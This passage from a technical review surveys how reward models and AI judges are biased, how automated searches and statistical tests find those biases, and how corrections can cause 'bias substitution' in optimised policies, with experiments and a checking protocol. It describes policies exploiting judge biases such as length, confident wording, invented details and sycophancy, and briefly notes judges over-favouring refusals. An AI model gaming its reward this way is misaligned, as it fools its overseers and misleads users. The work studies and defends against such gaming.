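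Wang and colleagues expect the choice of referee to matter little if it is capable and broadly shares human values, and they print examples so readers can see that the rewritten answers are worse. A person who reads the final candidates can reject a feature that the referee wrongly judged to be bad. For example, one candidate was advising users to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing them distress, which some people would consider good advice. But reading the final candidates cannot recover a bias that the referee judged acceptable in the first round.

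People would have to judge features earlier to find those biases. It takes about 200 verdicts to distinguish reliably between a feature that people choose 40% of the time and one they choose 50%, so checking all 64 initial guesses would take nearly 13,000 verdicts per topic. Checking a random sample of the features that both the reward model and the referee favor would take fewer verdicts.

Another option is to use several referees. In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), one model inspected another's reasoning before giving the final verdict. GPT-4o was the best inspector for appeals to authority and majority opinion, and GLM-5 was the best for sycophancy. A model's own resistance to a bias did not predict how well it corrected other models. Kimi-K2.5 resisted several biases better than any other model tested, yet did little to correct biased reasoning by Qwen2.5-72B. A mixed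 panel should catch more biases than a single referee, but it would still miss any bias that all its members share.

### Searches with other standards

Three other searches differ in where their guesses about biases come from and what counts as a fault. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) looks for features that make AI judges choose wrong answers. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's scores. *Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 project by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts from disagreements between people and AI judges.

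| Search | Judges searched | Source of the guesses | What makes a preference a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One reward model | Answers sorted by score | A stronger AI judge disagrees | 17 candidates, 10 confirmed |
| Lai and colleagues | Seven AI judges | Judges' explanations of their mistakes | More wrong answers win | 14 to 48 biases per judge |
| He and colleagues | One reward model | Pairs with different scores | It seems unrelated to quality, according to GPT-5.5 | 6 candidates |
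| *Auditing the Judge* | Several AI judges | Disagreements with people | People disagree | 5 features compared |

Lai and colleagues begin with seven known biases. A large "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair of answers to show one of these biases, and the judge picks a winner and explains why. When the judge picks the wrong answer, it has to justify that choice at greater length. The teacher then identifies biases in these justifications. The researchers test each bias on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, by rewriting every wrong answer to show that bias.

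This standard doesn't depend on a referee's taste, but it works only for questions with a correct answer. The counts also overstate the number of separate biases. The 14 found in Qwen3-8B include "elaboration", "explanation", "educational" and "educational value" bias, which may all be one preference for fuller explanations.

Length may also explain much of the effect. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the rewrites raised the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers to their original length, the rate was 27.9%. Because some increase remained, they conclude that length is not the main cause, but most of the increase had disappeared. Cutting also removes the ends of answers, which could make them less convincing for reasons other than length.

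Lai and colleagues also used ten of the biases to build a harder benchmark. They collected 1,341 rewritten pairs on which the model Qwen3-32B chose the wrong answer regardless of which answer came first. Human reviewers removed 163 faulty pairs in which the two answers were equivalent. On the remaining 1,178 pairs, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% on the original benchmark. The ten biases came from a judge with only 1.5 billion parameters, so large and small judges seem to share some weaknesses. The size of the increase is less informative because the researchers kept only pairs that Qwen3-32B had already judged wrongly.

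RewardExplainer tests each guess twice. It adds the guessed feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Guesses that pass both tests become examples for training the explainer. For one reward model, this training raised the share of guesses that passed both from 32% to 48%. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter would pass, so a guess from the trained explainer is still far from proven.

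He and colleagues obtained six candidate biases from 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. Most were familiar, such as padding, polished language and assertive wording. A less obvious one was adding a precise confidence level, such as "80–90%", which makes an answer look well calibrated. This finding is compatible with the penalty Fein and colleagues found for "I'm not entirely sure", because a number can make doubt sound like expertise.

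The team then added these features to rejected answers and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the discovered biases accounted for only 2.5 points of the gain. For a newer Skywork model, the advantage over ordinary data was 0.4 points.

*Auditing the Judge* identifies features from cases where people and AI judges disagree, and uses cases where they agree to measure how strongly each feature affects a verdict. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports figures from a preprint of 24 November 2026, which drew on 1,830 disagreements in five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average across judges. The other rates were 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for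 a professional tone, 8.3% for jargon and 7.9% for narrative structure. EconoTimes' summary gives 28.6% as the average for all five features, but the five rates average about 16%. Some verdicts might reverse after any rewrite, so these rates are easier to compare with one another than to interpret alone.

The project also proposes a correction that estimates each feature's effect and subtracts it from the verdict without retraining the judge. According to EconoTimes, the correction repaired about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias.

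Comparing AI judges with people can reveal biases that an AI referee would share. For example, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compared three AI judges with human annotators on more than 27,000 pairs. The judges preferred refusals of sensitive requests more often than people did, and disfavoured legal advice to take active steps such as calling the police. But this approach examines only disagreements, so it would miss a bias that people and judges share, such as a preference for jargon.

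### Why many guesses need correction

Any search that tests hundreds of features will flag some that have no effect, just by chance. Suppose 10 out of 320 features are real biases and the rest have no effect. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 16 of the 310 features with no effect will pass. Even if all ten real biases also pass, about 60% of the flagged features will be false positives.

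*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) evaluates searches in which language models proposed patterns in other models' behaviour and decided which were real. One task was to find dishes for which a model wrote longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers retested each reported pattern with 100 new queries. They estimated that every search method had a false discovery rate of at least 40%, meaning that on average at least 40% of the patterns it reported were false.

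They then added a statistical test based on e-values, which work like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that a pattern is real. If it is not, the expected final sum is at most $1, so a large sum is strong evidence. The method ranks the patterns by e-value and accepts the top k, where k is the largest number for which

k × (k-th largest e-value) ≥ K / α

K is the maximum number of guesses, fixed in advance, and α is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. With 100 guesses and α = 0.1, a single discovery needs an e-value of 1,000, but ten discoveries need only 100 each. The guarantee holds even when the guesses overlap, as "extra spacing" and "triple spaces" do.

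This correction brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer real patterns on average. Madras and colleagues recovered some of the loss with DISCO, a method that does not need K in advance.

Wang and colleagues use the stricter Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false discovery. This is practical because they test only the shortlisted features on new prompts, so they don't have to correct for all 320.

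BiasScope, by contrast, accepts a bias if the judge's error rate rises at all. A feature with no effect would pass this test about half the time. One accepted bias, "moral licensing", raised Qwen3-8B's error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three mistakes in 620 pairs. In later rounds, the judge's error rate on the unedited pairs was also 37.1%. Rewriting also sometimes makes a wrong answer right. In a sample of pairs, the share in which both answers matched rose from 6.6% to 8.5%, which could account for a small rise in apparent errors. The "elaboration" bias is much more convincing because it raised the error rate to 46.8%.

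### What a search of image judges would need

The guessing stage would be the easiest to adapt. A vision-language model could look at pictures made from one prompt, sorted by score, and suggest what the high-scoring ones have in common. Wang and colleagues cite Dunlap and colleagues (2024), who used language models to describe the differences between two sets of images.

Editing images would be harder than editing text, because a change such as adding a sunset to a photograph also alters the light on every surface, whereas adding spaces to a sentence leaves its words alone. Researchers could use editing models from several companies and check whether anything besides the target feature had changed. Mannering and colleagues did something similar with faces, editing 40 attributes and measuring how each affected the score. They took the attributes from a fixed list, so the experiment could not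 discover new ones.

Madras and colleagues ran three of their five tasks on image generators, looking for patterns such as an unusual number of cats of one colour. Their statistical method therefore works with pictures, but they applied it to generators' output rather than judges' preferences. Using it to search for a judge's biases would require edited pairs of pictures instead of prompts.

Finding a referee may be the main difficulty. Some vision-language judges give higher scores to brighter pictures, so they might reward the biases that the search is meant to find. Human referees are more practical for pictures than for long texts. Experts in an earlier study typically took about 25 seconds to compare a pair of paintings. At that rate, 200 verdicts would take less than an hour and a half.

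Human judgment would not be a sufficient standard for every feature, because raters also seem to favour attractive faces when asked to rate only image quality. For such features, researchers would have to set a rule in advance, for example that a person's looks should not affect a score for technical quality.

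## What a check before training can and cannot establish

A developer who finds that a judge rewards triple spaces or invented details will usually correct the judge and test it again. A better result on the second test does not guarantee a better policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that works and one that makes the policy worse can produce identical results on any fixed test set. In one such failure, which they call bias substitution, the policy stops exploiting the corrected feature and exploits another instead.

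### Correcting a single feature

The theory starts from a list of features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. A judge's linear reliance on them is the set of weights g that best predicts its scores across the test set:

score ≈ g₁ × feature 1 + g₂ × feature 2 + …

Fitting the weights together separates features that tend to occur together. If the long answers in the test set are also confident, the weight on length reflects only what length adds once confidence is taken into account. Correcting a single feature then means subtracting its contribution:

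corrected score = score − g₁ × feature 1

After the correction, the judge's reliance on feature 1 is exactly zero on the same test set, and its reliance on the other features is unchanged. The corrected judge is bound to pass a retest of feature 1 on that set, so the retest would provide no new information.

The effect on a policy is harder to predict. Suppose length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 in the starting model's answers and correlate at −0.4, so longer answers tend to be less confident. The judge adds 0.5 points per standard deviation of length and 0.3 per standard deviation of confidence, and β is 1. If both features are normally distributed, training shifts the mean of each by its own reward plus the correlation times the other's reward, all divided by β.

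| Judge | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.38 | 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Length reward removed | −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12 | 0.30 |

Longer answers were less confident, so the reward for length had limited how much confidence rose. With that reward removed, confidence rises three times as much, although the judge rewards confidence exactly as much as before. The correction looks like a complete success on the fixed test set.

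### Five outcomes with the same test result

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimised against the original judge with one optimised against the corrected judge. They check whether true quality rose or fell, and whether the average of any other irrelevant feature changed. A feature is irrelevant if it gives no further information about quality once the prompt and the other features are known.

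The example can produce every outcome if the judge also rewards quality and if quality and confidence are uncorrelated. Removing the length reward then changes average confidence and average quality, each by −0.5 times its correlation with length.

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.20 | Success |
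| −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.20 | +0.20 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.20 | −0.20 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.20 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Each row describes a different starting model, but the judge, the correction and the test set are the same. Any score calculated from the test set is therefore the same in every row, whether it measures accuracy, win rate or reliance on length. Knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help predict the outcome of training, because the outcome depends on which features occur together in the starting model's answers, and the test set consists of other answers. The published proof works the same way with different numbers.

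Tests that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a policy may change partly because the correction has made optimisation stronger or weaker. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after a correction.

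Measurements on the two policies' outputs can distinguish the outcomes. In the table, the changes in confidence and quality together identify every row, but neither is enough alone. The researchers prove this in general, though the proof adds little because the outcomes are defined by those changes. In practice, it is hard to measure true quality and to know which features to track.

### How far the theory applies

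The impossibility result applies only when the test set differs from the starting model's own outputs. A developer who samples answers from the starting model and knows β can weight each answer by e^(r/β) and estimate the optimised policy's averages without training anything. This method works only for light optimisation. In the example with length and confidence, 1,000 answers weighted for the original judge are about as informative as 800 ordinary ones. With heavier optimisation (β = 0.2), they are only about as informative as four, because a few high-scoring answers carry nearly all the weight.

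The proof also shows only that misleading cases exist, not that they are common. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models and optimised policies against them, using other reward models as the standard of quality. The ten models' accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N and 0.61 with the results of PPO. A fixed test is therefore informative, but it can't show for certain whether a particular correction worked.

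The definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it covers any change in another irrelevant feature when quality fails to improve, even a decrease. In the published proof, the other feature decreases. Real measurements never show a change of exactly zero, so the researchers allow a margin of error, and the margin they choose can determine how they classify a borderline case.

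In other respects, the theory can miss substitution. Length often carries some information about quality, and when it does, it counts as relevant under the theory and a shift towards it does not count as substitution. The theory also covers only averages, so it would miss a policy becoming overconfident on hard questions and too hesitant on easy ones if its average confidence stayed the same.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

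To test whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-V2-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran each version four times for 600 steps each. They tested the policies on the multiple-choice MMLU and on TriviaQA, which has general-knowledge questions without answer options. For TriviaQA, they also collected the policies' estimates of how likely each answer was to be right.

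| Penalty per 100 tokens | Answer length (tokens) | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 60% | 56% | 81% |
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

Training without a penalty hardly changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty must have caused the decline. Stated confidence also became less informative. The chance that a random correct answer was given higher confidence than a random wrong one fell from 72% without a penalty to 65% with the larger penalty. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have seen shorter answers and no downside.

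The evidence that the policy exploited confidence instead of length is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 24 points with no penalty and 43 with the larger penalty, mainly because accuracy fell by 15 points. Stated confidence rose by only four. The researchers did not test whether confidence had more influence on the reward after training, or whether the policy refused more questions.

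Some of the damage may be overcorrection, because the size of the penalty was set arbitrarily rather than estimated from how much Skywork-V2-8B rewards length. At 8 points per 100 tokens, an answer gains 2.7 points by being 34 tokens shorter, slightly more than the 2.52 points that the same reward model gives for invented details. The size of the damage is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy with the larger penalty is 29% to 52%, and the smaller penalty's effects could mostly be due to chance.

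Sycophancy did not clearly change in this run, although a length penalty could have favoured it. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to the Reddit posters in Cheng and colleagues' study whom forum readers had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the post, replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average than those that did not.

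### Length calibration and the survey of 30 corrections

A judge can pass a test and still mislead selection, as an earlier correction for length bias shows. In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed plotting a reward model's scores for many answers against their length, fitting a smooth curve, and subtracting the curve's value at each answer's length from its score. This method assumes that true quality does not depend on length.

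The curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose answers to an easy question have 100 or 120 words and all score 1, while answers to a harder one have 400 or 420 words and all score 3. Length doesn't affect the score within either question, but across both, the score rises by 2 points over 300 words. Subtracting that trend takes about 0.13 points more from the longer answer to each question. The correction therefore penalizes length where there was no bias, and this affects best-of-N because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

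Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they retested the calibration on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. When they pooled all the answers to general chat prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but within prompts it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, a weak preference for longer answers (0.09) became a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.23). When the reward models picked the best of 64 arithmetic solutions, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the others changed by less than a percentage point. The activation repair did better on the chat prompts, moving the correlation within prompts towards zero for all five models. Some of the same researchers had developed that repair.

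A fixed test can expose this kind of reversal if the developer reports the results for each part separately. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) applied the same calibration to the reward model FsfairX and tested it on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the wrong answer was presented more elaborately, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the right answer was. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so it did not reveal that one bias had replaced its opposite.

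Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though two of these did so only in the researchers' own retests. Another 12 reported better outputs after optimisation but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's outputs. None measured the optimised policy's confidence.

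The survey shows that the developers of most corrections have not provided the evidence needed to call the corrections successful, but not that the corrections fail. Nobody can meet this standard of evidence completely, because a developer who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy can still miss a shift to some other feature.

### Newer corrections and their evidence

Shinoda and colleagues correct several biases at once without retraining the reward model. They choose five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with it. When the model scores a new answer, they set each of these neurons to its median activity over a sample of 500 comparisons. The neurons then have the same activity for every answer, whatever its formatting.

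The method is described as causal because it fixes an intermediate step between the answer and the score. But its neurons are chosen by correlation, so some of them may also carry information about quality.

The effects were small. On RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate presentation, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other. The team then used both reward models to label preference data and trained two language models on the results. In all four combinations of reward model and language model, the correction raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. Scores on another benchmark, MT-Bench, rose in two cases and fell in two. Average answer length changed by about 2% at most, so the method avoided the side effects of a strong length penalty partly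 because its effect was small.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the reward model's output layer. They first train a small network to represent named features, such as length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, using both ordinary answers and controlled rewrites. For each feature a, they find the direction C in which the activations vary with it and reduce the output weights w along that direction:

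new w = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

The method sets the strength λ separately for each feature, with a limit on how much general accuracy may fall. For a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then combines the highest-ranked edits. It does not need data on which answers people preferred, and in tests 100 examples usually led to the same choice as the full dataset.

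Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons in which style conflicts with people's choices. The RM-Bench and Chatbot Arena tests have the weakness that length calibration exposed. They consist only of cases where following style leads to the wrong answer, so a judge with the opposite bias would also do well.

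Evidence from optimised policies is more useful. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two language models against the reward model RM-Mistral-7B before and after the edit, and had Claude Sonnet 5 assess the answers.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
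| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

They also compared the original and edited reward models in best-of-N selection with 16, 64 and 256 candidates. This comes much closer to what Lamparth and colleagues ask for, because it covers two starting models and tracks several features in the policies' outputs. However, the main results leave out the policies' confidence and their accuracy on factual questions, the two measures that revealed the damage from the length penalty. The main results also rely on one AI judge for quality, and on a reward model whose benchmark scores had improved more than most.

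### Four checks, from cheapest to most expensive

A developer can begin by testing for known biases, using counterfactual pairs for features such as length, lists, hedging and agreement with the user. Testing ten features with 200 pairs each takes 2,000 pairs and 4,000 scores, which a reward model can produce with little compute. Human verdicts are the main expense, since collecting three per pair would require 6,000. This check can show that the judge rewards a feature, but not how often a policy will produce it, and it misses any feature not on the list.

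The next step is an open search like the one that found the triple spaces. Testing about 320 features on at least 16 prompts each takes more than 5,000 rewrites per topic, plus retests and a person to read the final candidates. The search can still miss features that are rare in the sampled answers or that the referee also rates highly. Its main use at this stage is to add features to the list the developer will track during optimisation.

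Best-of-N then tests the judge on outputs that the judge itself has selected. The developer uses two models from different families to generate, say, 256 answers each to 500 prompts, or 256,000 answers in total. Smaller values of N can reuse these answers, and testing a corrected judge only requires scoring them again. For each N, the developer measures the quality of the chosen answers against human verdicts or known solutions, along with their length, confidence, sycophancy and any features the search found. For pictures, the list might include colour saturation and people's apparent age, gender and race. Otherwise, after a correction for attractiveness, a generator could still learn to make people look younger, which PickScore also rewards.

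N has to rise because a small value can be misleading. In the earlier sycophancy example, corrections score 1, 95% of agreeing answers score 0, and the other 5%, which are persuasive, score 3. If half of a model's answers agree with the user, choosing the best of four lowers that rate to about 15%, because most groups of four contain a correction but no persuasive answer. A group of 64 usually contains a persuasive answer, so the rate rises to 80%.

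If a correction lowers the quality of the answers chosen by best-of-N, the developer can rescore the same answers with the correction at a quarter, half and three quarters of its strength. If one of these versions picks better answers than the original judge, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed information about quality. Best-of-N cannot show what happens on outputs the model would produce only after training.

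A developer can go further with short training runs. The same starting model is trained several times against the original judge and several times against the corrected one, and the developer measures the same features on both sets of outputs. Lamparth and colleagues did this with 12 runs, each of which needed only a single GPU because they trained a small set of added weights on a 3-billion-parameter model. A larger model may learn ways to raise the score that a small one does not. A short run can also end before the damage appears. The image generator Janus-Pro, for example, began to collapse only after about 1,200 steps of training against HPS, twice the length of Lamparth and colleagues' runs. To catch a failure that late, the developer has to measure the same features throughout the full training run.
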